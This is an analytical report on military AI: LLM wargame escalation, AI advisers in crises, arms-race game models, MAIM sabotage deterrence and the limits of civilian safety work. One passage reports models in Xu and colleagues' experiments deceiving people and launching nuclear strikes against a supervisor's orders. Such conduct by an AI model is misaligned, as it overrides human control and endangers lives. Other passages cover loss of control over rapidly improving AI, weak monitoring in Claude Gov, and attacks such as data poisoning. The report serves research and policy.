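*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

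League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives models are given in a game rather than from the models' own dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had earlier attributed it to the texts that models learn from, which contain a great deal about coercion and nuclear strategy and much less about how crises de-escalate. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right from a few runs of three cases. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne gave his models stronger goals and had them choose moves from a menu, while League and Dawson had theirs write their own.

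The two explanations are compatible. An objective may determine whether a model looks for a way to win, and its training may determine which methods it considers. Payne's results fit both, since GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the scenario but also differed from Claude's and Gemini's in the same scenario. The result with Red is awkward for governments because a real state would almost certainly give its software an objective. Rivera and colleagues make a similar point about their own prompts.

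Researchers could separate the causes with the method used in *The Prompt War* (2025), an experiment on how models decide whether to intervene militarily. It gives a model the same text repeatedly while changing a few details, such as the probability of victory, the number of casualties or the extent of international condemnation. In Payne's games, researchers could keep the story fixed and change only the deadline, then only the objective, then only the menu of options. Each version would need many runs, and Payne's 21 games across seven scenarios provide only three per scenario. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests as models change. Payne expected newer versions to replace the ones he tested before long, and by October 2026 they had.

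People escalate in wargames too. League and Dawson note that games give human players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action, since nobody dies and players who have travelled to take part gain little by declining to act. They argue in War on the Rocks that researchers should compare AI players with human ones instead of with perfection. That comparison still does not favour machines. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use, possibly because computer models leave out the non-material costs of war. Since that study predates current language models, the cause may be something more general about making such decisions at a distance.

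Payne suggests two explanations for his models' willingness to use nuclear weapons. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because we have only seen crises that ended without nuclear use. Games between language models cannot be used to determine which is right because, as Panda and Reddie put it in War on the Rocks, they provide data about language models and not about the human behaviour behind real conflicts. They are therefore a poor way to predict what the Russian government would do, but they remain relevant if the Russian or US government starts asking a language model for advice.

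### Advising a leader

A model that plays a head of state makes every decision itself, whereas an adviser affects events only when someone listens. Suppose a leader, left alone, would use force in 10 per cent of crises of a certain kind. An AI adviser recommends force in 30 per cent of them, independently of the leader's first view. If the leader adopts the adviser's view in one crisis out of five and otherwise ignores it, the chance of force is

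0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

Suppose a leader acting alone would have a 10 per cent chance of escalating a crisis, and an AI model in sole charge would have a 30 per cent chance. If the leader follows the model's advice half the time, the chance is 20 per cent. Simulations that put the model in sole charge may therefore overstate the effect of an aggressive adviser. They could also understate it, because software that drafts the list of options can influence a leader who rejects its first choice. For example, a leader is less likely to propose a ceasefire if the list omits it. Rivera and colleagues add that officials may come to approve recommendations with little thought, a form of automation bias.

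A model's advice can depend on which country is asking. For *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) tested eight models on foreign policy questions. Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to choose escalatory responses, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and the larger Llama 70B tended to choose less intense ones. All eight gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. CSIS attributes the differences between models to training data and fine-tuning. These models are older, and newer ones may have other biases, but the test is cheap enough for a defence ministry to repeat before it buys a model.

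It is harder to find out how AI advice affects experienced people. In 2023 CSIS ran randomised crisis games with experienced players. *Algorithmic Stability*, its report on the games, concluded that human decisions remain central to crisis management, even when algorithms support them. It also found that gaps in a state's knowledge of its rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the two are already fighting. If that is right, uncertainty about a rival's AI may do more to widen wars than to start them. But it is hard to reproduce in a game the long period before a war, when leaders have many reasons to wait and little to gain from a bold move.

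*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) uses an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to examine what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. These officers are much closer to senior command than West Point cadets, and the survey asked about the level of decision that matters here. Trust determines how often an officer follows advice, which is the one-in-five figure in the example above. But an officer may say he trusts a system and then overrule it, or distrust it and follow it because time is short. A direct test would give two groups of officers the same crisis, show an AI recommendation to only one group, and compare their decisions. Some of the recommendations should be deliberately bad, to test whether the officers notice.

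### The decision to go to war

In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) express concern that existing AI systems will influence governments' decisions about whether and when to go to war, and they say early signs of this are already visible. They are not describing a superintelligence that takes control. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University as saying that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it remains uncertain how far they have brought it into actual military decisions.

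A standard model of bargaining shows how AI could affect this choice without recommending war at all. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each of them 15. A thinks it would win with probability p, while B puts A's chance of winning at q. A will accept any settlement that gives it at least 100p − 15, which is what it expects from fighting. B will concede up to 100q + 15. They can settle peacefully if

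p − q ≤ 0.30

Suppose two states, A and B, are in a dispute, and each would lose the equivalent of 15 per cent of what is at stake by going to war. If both put A's chance of winning at 60 per cent, both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 45 and 75 per cent of the stakes. But if A's software raises A's estimate to 80 per cent and B's software lowers B's estimate to 40 per cent, A will demand at least 65 per cent and B will offer at most 55, so no settlement is better than war for both.

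Each government's software might well err in that government's favour. It would have much better data on its own side's forces than on the enemy's, and officials might supply the data their leaders want to see, as the KGB's officers did with VRYAN. The problem is worse when both sides expect smaller losses from war. If uncrewed weapons cut each side's expected losses from 15 to 5, a disagreement of more than ten percentage points is enough to prevent a settlement.

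The model leaves out much, including leaders who want war for domestic reasons and disputes over things that can't be divided. Its main lesson is that testing only one side's forecasting tool is not enough, because two tools that are each moderately overconfident can together leave no settlement that both sides would accept.

### Using AI to calm a crisis

By the same reasoning, AI could also make escalation less likely. If better analysis lowered A's estimate to 70 per cent and raised B's to 50, A would accept 55, B would offer up to 65, and a settlement would be possible again. AI could also help officials look for settlements they had not considered, such as one in which A gets the fishing grounds it cares about and B keeps the island.

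The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) reports the work of a study group at the Harvard Kennedy School, organised by Anatoly Levshin, on alternative uses of AI in militarised bargaining and crisis diplomacy. This subject is useful because much of the other research covers only whether a machine will attack. A foreign ministry could use a model to draft several versions of a message and predict how a suspicious reader in the other government would interpret each one. Interpreters and country specialists already do this, but few of them may be available in the middle of the night. Since the models in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment could not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds, a ministry should use such predictions to raise questions for its specialists, not to replace them.

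AI can also slow decisions down if leaders use the time it saves. A staff that needs twelve minutes instead of six hours to prepare options leaves ministers nearly six hours to argue, check the facts and call the other side. They will use those hours only if they believe the other side is not about to use its own faster planning to attack. A government could decide in advance that faster staff work will not shorten the time set aside for consultation. It could also require the software to include at least one way out of the crisis in every list of options, which would address the absence of concessions in Payne's games.

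Such safeguards can be tested, but only up to a point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that no method can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Even if a ministry's AI adviser proposed a ceasefire in a thousand simulated crises, the ministry could not conclude that it would do so in a real one, with a deadline and an objective that nobody had tested.

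Rivals' estimates would converge more if they shared one tool than if each side had its own. But a state may gain from hiding what it knows. If state A learned from a shared model that state B would concede up to 75, A could demand 75, even though it would have accepted 45. B would foresee this and feed the model false information about how much it would concede. A mediator who kept each side's data secret could reduce the problem if both governments trusted the mediator and the software's developers.

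## Are states in an AI arms race, and what follows if they are?

The United States and China compete over military AI, but spending on it is too small to count as an arms race under the usual scholarly definition. What either government should do depends more on whether a state would still want to race if it knew that its rival was holding back than on whether the competition meets that definition.

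### What counts as an arms race

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Under this definition, states are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace treated growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for a rapid rise in spending or forces, as in the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914.

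Scharre thinks that the United States and China arguably meet the arms race conditions on capabilities and linked policies, but that military AI does not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. The summary of Scharre's October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez gives the share as roughly 1 per cent.

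The 2026 budget proposal gives a similar figure. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.3 per cent of the $1.01 trillion that the White House proposed for national defence. The comparison is rough, because the autonomy category includes the drones and boats themselves and excludes AI in other programmes.

Total military spending looks more like an arms race, at least on the American side. The $1.01 trillion proposal was 13 per cent above the previous year, and in January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion in 2027. China announced an increase of 7.2 per cent for 2025, above Wallace's normal range but below his 10 per cent threshold. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and actual spending may differ from what was proposed. Growth above the threshold in both countries would show a general arms race, in which AI might play only a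 small part.

Wallace's test could hardly detect an arms race in AI anyway. If a government spends 1 per cent of its military budget on AI and doubles that amount in a year while everything else stays the same, total spending grows by only 1 per cent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon AI spending. From the 2020 estimate, such a rise would have taken AI from 0.7 to 3.5 per cent of the original budget and increased total spending by 2.8 per cent, which is less than normal growth. The low share shows that military AI is not straining either country's finances, but a race in a cheap technology could still be dangerous.

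Other measures are no easier to use. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington research institute CEPA, lists deployed military systems, research spending, manufacturing and business adoption as possible metrics. It finds mixed results that point to an American lead, but warns that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story.

People who think states are in an AI arms race can point to what governments say and order. China's armed forces use the term "intelligentised" warfare for the kind of war they expect AI to bring. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into various military systems and called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He added that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment between humans and AI. Hegseth's order and remarks are good evidence that American officials believe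 they are racing. To show that this is an arms race by Wallace's definition, researchers would also need to show that each country's programmes respond to the other's.

### Adoption and the security dilemma

Scharre calls the contest an "adoption competition". He argues that armies usually gain most from a new technology by finding the best way to use it, even if they did not get it first or do not have the best version. Armies had to work out how to use tanks and aeroplanes, for example. Early adopters can also gain economically. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia.

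If Scharre is right, a country could outspend its rival on AI and still fall behind because its officers do not know what to do with the software. This is hard to check in peacetime, and Scharre himself says that armed forces never really know what works until they fight.

Scharre considers the security dilemma a better description of the contest than an arms race. In a security dilemma, both sides can end up worse off even if they spend little. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. Scharre fears a similar "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more of its operations to keep up until commanders can no longer control the fighting, though he expects this shift to take decades. Stock exchanges faced a version of this problem with high-frequency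 trading. Regulators made them halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt a war.

Competition might also lead armed forces to field AI before they have tested it properly. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The example shows that armed forces do cut testing, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so ending the competition with China would not remove all the pressure to rush.

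### Two games

Reassurance can stop a race only if the states would rather not be in one. Suppose two states each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a state in two games.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
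| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In the trust dilemma, the best choice depends on what the state expects. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back too when

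4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > ½. Inspections that raise p from 0.4 to 0.7 would change its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma the same inspections would change nothing, because racing is worth one point more at every value of p.

Stopping a race in the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for racing would do this, and fast detection could too. Suppose the rival has a probability v of discovering the race early enough to catch up, which cuts the racing state's payoff from 4 to 2. The expected payoff from racing against a state that holds back is then 4 − 2v, which is less than the payoff of 3 from mutual restraint when v is above one half. Detection works here only because the rival can respond in time. In the trust dilemma, it is enough for each state to believe that the other is holding back.

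In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) is so dangerous that a contest over it would be a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

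That conclusion also depends on how bad it is for a state to hold back while its rival races. If this outcome were worth −20 instead of 1 in the table's trust dilemma, a state would need to be about 96 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so a very low value is plausible. Their case for imperfect verification therefore holds only if the dangers of racing are large even compared with the danger of losing the race.

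### Models of safety in a race

States that race also decide how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster. If it does, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

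Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower will accept losing only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

or s ≤ Δ/e. A leader that wants to stay ahead can be no safer than this. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. Doubling the lead has the same effect.

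Surprisingly, information can make a race more dangerous in this model. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both skill levels, the lead averages one-third, so safety does too, and the chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent. Teams that know they are nearly level are tempted to cut safety, because a small cut could decide the race. Information helps when it reveals a lead of more than 0.5, which happens in only a quarter of cases.

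Adding teams usually reduces safety as well. Five teams that knew nothing about anyone's skill would each choose a safety level of 0.2 in this example.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended this kind of analysis to competition between states. For governments, the result about information is a weaker argument for secrecy than it seems, because the effect of information depends on what it reveals. A trust dilemma may ease if an inspector reports that a rival has stopped racing, but the leading state may skip tests if it learns from intelligence that the rival is racing and only two months behind.

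Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes a single winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and both assumptions may be wrong for military AI. An army rarely wins everything by fielding a system first, and an unreliable system may lose battles. Scharre notes that armed forces have their own strong reasons to want robust equipment. The model therefore fits a contest for one decisive technology better than the gradual adoption of targeting or logistics software.

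### What intensifies or moderates competition

The payoffs and beliefs in these games depend on the wider relationship between the states. Black and colleagues apply a list of factors from a 2018 RAND study to military AI. The number of great powers, shifts of power between them and uncertainty can intensify competition. Economic interdependence, international institutions, ways for governments to consult each other, democracy, nuclear deterrence and joint work on shared problems tend to moderate it. The effects of national identity, domestic interests, leaders' goals and the type of armed forces depend on the context.

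National AI industries share money, researchers, algorithms and data across borders, so a state that starts a race could lose access to resources it needs. Black and colleagues note that governments are trying to separate their AI industries from those of other countries, especially China. Separation may protect each side from the other's pressure, but it also gives each side less to lose by racing and could turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

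Consultation affects what governments believe about each other. Black and colleagues report that governments have said they need new ways to consult each other in crises involving military AI, but these hardly existed in 2024. AI can improve intelligence about a rival, but it can also make the rival's behaviour harder to predict.

Many of the experts Black and colleagues interviewed expected military AI to intensify competition, while others hoped that shared dangers would lead rivals to cooperate. Black and colleagues call the net effect uncertain. They list factors without indicating how much each one matters, so the list could hardly support a firmer answer. They also note that AI is difficult to separate from other sources of tension, such as Taiwan and the war in Ukraine. If the United States and China would arm over Taiwan in any case, AI may change what they buy more than how fiercely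 they compete.

### The contest over the most advanced AI

Black and colleagues distinguish contests with rules and a winner, such as a negotiation, from competition between great powers, which has no agreed end. Supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) think this one does have an end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace their view to four assumptions:

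- It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI when its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.
- A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other state is racing already or is likely to start.

This view has influenced American politics. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

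The strongest argument that a lead in AI could last is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A small lead could then grow faster than rivals could copy the advances behind it. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would happen, because they expect diminishing returns, and limits on hardware and electricity that might favour China. Their view is a forecast, since nobody has yet seen this process run its course.

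Arbel and Tokson's evidence on copying is stronger. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, then trained their own models on the outputs. A leader's advances may therefore help its rivals advance too. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. An American lead in chips may therefore last longer than one in algorithms.

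Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that domination may require a very large lead. For example, a state with AI at a hypothetical level 30 might defeat a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival that falls behind can also steal a model. They report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means protection against the most capable states.

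### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would be decisive but argue that racing for it would be a mistake. A rival whose spies can steal the work will keep up, and one whose spies cannot has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A state could avoid this dilemma if its rival had not noticed what was at stake, but then the state would have no reason to race. It could also hide its progress, though this is hard with enormous data centres. Or it could run such a close race that the rival still expected to win, but that would leave it no spare time for safety.

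Even a state that avoided war could lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage probably requires the AI to improve very rapidly, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have power over their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the liberal democracy that an American project was meant to protect.

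Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful AI to study and to help with their work, so slowing down would delay safety too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next arrives. Many safety methods also depend on developers being able to stop. A test that finds a dangerous ability is of little use if the race keeps a government from pausing. And technical research cannot prevent a frightened rival from starting a war.

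Among the critics, Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last, while Katzke and Futerman assume that it would be decisive. Together they suggest that a lead is either not worth racing for or too dangerous to race for. This leaves out a lead that is valuable but too small to provoke an attack. Arbel and Tokson think such a lead is worth having, as in any other industry, and would pursue it without giving up safety rules. The critics' arguments are therefore convincing against an all-out race but much less so against ordinary competition.

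Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also adjust a prisoner's dilemma to try to show that racing is not in a state's interest. They start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but these payoffs still favour it. A state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if the rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race. They also argue that cooperation brings extra benefits. If these raised the payoff for mutual restraint to 4, a state should hold back whenever its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

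Whether a state builds superintelligence then depends largely on what it expects its rival to do. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would stop if an agreement lowered the chance of China building one to 5 per cent.

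Talk of a race can shift these estimates in the opposite direction. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments invested relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies let anyone download their models. They warned that a state that starts to race could convince its rival to do the same. Arbel and Tokson make a similar argument about official language. Neither paper shows that American statements have changed Chinese policy, which would be the most useful evidence.

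### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter bids for dominance instead of racing. Eric Schmidt, one of its co-authors, also led the 2021 commission. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project by covert sabotage, a cyberattack or, as a last resort, a physical attack on its data centres, so no state would try. The threat deters mainly by denial. Katzke and Futerman see the same likelihood of attack as a reason to fear a race, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope it will prevent one.

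The comparison with nuclear deterrence is limited because a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, while a state under MAIM has to act before its rival finishes building its system. It must therefore know what the rival is doing inside its data centres. If ten of 200 large data centres were secretly training a forbidden system, and intelligence agencies identified nine of them but also wrongly suspected 19 others, only about a third of the suspected sites would be real targets. A missile strike on one of the rest could start a war without stopping any forbidden training.

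Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise other difficulties. States might protect their projects so well that sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, leaving missiles as the only threat. MAIM also requires each government to understand in advance that its rivals consider such a project intolerable, because a government that did not believe this might carry on and provoke an attack. States that expect to fight over AI may also train systems to seek power over their enemies, which could make those systems harder for anyone to control.

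They still do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which danger is greater. RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, contains a related disagreement over whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. MAIM would have to work during that ambiguous period, when states are least sure how close their rivals are to AGI.

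Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Sabotaging data centres would not stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms or making better chips. As these improve, developers may be able to train the same system with fewer chips spread over many sites, leaving an opponent with no obvious target. Until then, the threat of sabotage could give governments time to develop safety methods and negotiate limits, unless it had already made them too suspicious to talk.

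## What does civilian AI safety work cover, and what does it leave out?

Researchers in civilian AI safety test what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. They seldom study how a rival government would react to a model that passes these tests. Some of the main civilian laws and agreements on AI also exclude military use.

### What safety researchers do

Testers look for dangerous capabilities by giving a model tasks that require skills people could misuse, such as finding weaknesses in a practice computer network, and measuring how often it succeeds. They look for unwanted behaviour by giving the model a simulated job and checking whether it deceives its supervisor or goes beyond its instructions. Some of these simulations are already military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025)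 on 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. The models deceived people and took catastrophic actions without being told to, and in some cases launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce these risks. Companies have since replaced these models, but the same method can be used on newer ones.

Robustness tests check whether a model still gives the right answer when someone blurs an image or plants a misleading document in its files. Incident reports record what went wrong in real use so other developers can look for the same fault.

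The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes three layers of safeguards in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Monitoring software looks for harmful activity while the model is in use and can sometimes intervene. Users must also accept a policy that prohibits certain uses.

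These layers are weaker in Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but the software cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is only a contract, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means, and the company cannot directly see what the military does with the model. A military that adopts a civilian model therefore does not get all of the civilian safeguards, and the developer may learn of a failure only if the military reports it.

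### How civilian rules treat military use

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that public or private organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters for products with both civilian and military uses. If a firm sold the same image-recognition program to hospitals and to an army, the Act could apply to the hospital product but not to the army's use. National security remains the responsibility of EU member states, so the exemption reflects the limits of the EU's powers and is not necessarily a judgement that military AI is safe.

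The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI. A language model that helps someone attack a network falls within that scope, but a program that can only recognise tanks does not.

Britain's AI Security Institute works closer to defence. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and directed it towards dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons. These dangers mostly concern how others might use AI against Britain, which is a separate subject from how Russia views the British forces' own AI.

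Developers' usage policies can apply directly to military customers, but they cover only a few uses. In January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2026, OpenAI published principles that exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons from its Pentagon contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

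Both policies would probably allow software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, since a person formally decides. Claude reportedly did this job within Maven during the Iran war. Yet faster targeting of this kind might make an opponent fear that its missiles could be destroyed. The limits address the people a weapon might kill and the citizens a government might watch, but leave most of the strategic questions open.

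Diplomats have divided the subject in a similar way. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a SIPRI study by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), reports that negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital technology, largely left out how someone might turn civilian AI into a weapon, because military AI was beyond the talks' scope. Meanwhile, the main talks on military AI concentrated on systems that armed forces develop. Both sets of talks can therefore overlook a civilian model that worsens relations between states.

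### Who is protected, and from whom?

| | Civilian AI safety | Strategic research on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Users and the public | The people of every state that a war might involve |
| Who the adversary is | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states that misuse a model, and sometimes the model itself | Another government, which reacts to what it thinks the system can do |
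| What counts as failure | The system causes harm, disobeys or helps someone to misuse it | A state strikes first, misreads its rival or builds up arms, even if every system works |
| What researchers can publish | Test methods and many results, without details that would help an attacker | Theory, scenarios and wargames, but seldom the performance of systems in service |

The fields overlap more than the table suggests. Boulanin and colleagues sort the dangers of civilian AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks, which are unintended harms to society at large, such as an arms race. Safety tests mostly cover misuse and accidents, because a tester can give one model a dangerous request or a confusing input and watch what it does. No such test exists for an arms race, which depends on what several governments do over many years.

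Publication is a more practical obstacle to joint work. Civilian researchers improve their methods by checking one another's results, but a defence ministry that published the error rate of its targeting software would help an opponent hide from it. Even in civilian AI, Boulanin and colleagues found that the large companies were unevenly transparent about how they manage risk.

### When a better system is more frightening

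A system can pass every safety test and still make war more likely. For example, software that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers might recognise 70 per cent of them and mistake ten in every 1,000 civilian lorries for launchers. A new version might recognise 95 per cent of launchers and mistake only one lorry in 1,000. A safety evaluator should welcome the new version, because attacks would mistakenly kill far fewer lorry drivers.

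Suppose the opponent has 20 launchers and every launcher the software recognises is destroyed. With the old software, six launchers survive on average, and the chance of the opponent losing all 20 is less than one in 1,000. With the new software, one survives on average, and that chance rises to about 36 per cent. The upgrade therefore gives the opponent a reason to fire early, even though it also protects civilians.

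Designers can usually adjust a classifier to trade missed objects against false alarms, so the army could hold detection at 70 per cent and use the whole improvement to spare more lorries. But the opponent could not check the setting, and the army could change it in minutes.

SIPRI (2025) warned that autonomy in non-nuclear systems may threaten second-strike capability in this way. It also described a different danger, that a decision-support system gives opaque recommendations that push a leader towards acting. Civilian methods are directly useful against this second danger. If a model often mistakes a military exercise for preparations to invade, testers can find the error and developers can try to correct it before a crisis. More reliable early warning also helps. Whether reliability improves stability depends on how a working system affects the other side.

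Besides measuring errors, safety evaluators could ask which of an opponent's forces a military AI system would put at risk and how the opponent might respond. They would need intelligence about those forces, which civilian testers rarely have, and a judgement about foreign leaders that no benchmark can provide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes current safety methods as insufficient to ensure that advanced models in military use reduce risk when strategic interactions between nations are taken into account.

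### Attacks on military AI

Deliberate attacks on AI systems concern both fields. An attacker might corrupt the data a system learns from, feed it misleading inputs or cut it off from information it needs. Safety researchers study such attacks as a problem of robustness. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026, examines how they could affect relations between states. It analyses five scenarios and presents five findings, on credibility, the offence–defence balance, attribution, non-state actors and shared communications.

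RAND found that adversaries and allies may lose confidence in Britain's defences if they think its AI is vulnerable, whether or not it is. An adversary that thinks it can blind an air-defence system is harder to deter. Britain could demonstrate how well the system resists interference, but doing so could help an attacker.

The second finding is that attacks on AI may tip the offence–defence balance towards offence. One reason, according to the European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank, is that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training one. Making a system more resilient also often means giving up some performance, and fixing one weakness can make another worse.

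An earlier RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), gives reason to doubt that whatever works in a laboratory will work in a war. It examined attacks meant to hide objects from the Pentagon's algorithms and found many of them infeasible in practice, because the attacker would have to know too much about the system and would struggle to deliver the attack. Older techniques that do not target AI could be cheaper. The study covers only this kind of attack and predates the wide military use of language models.

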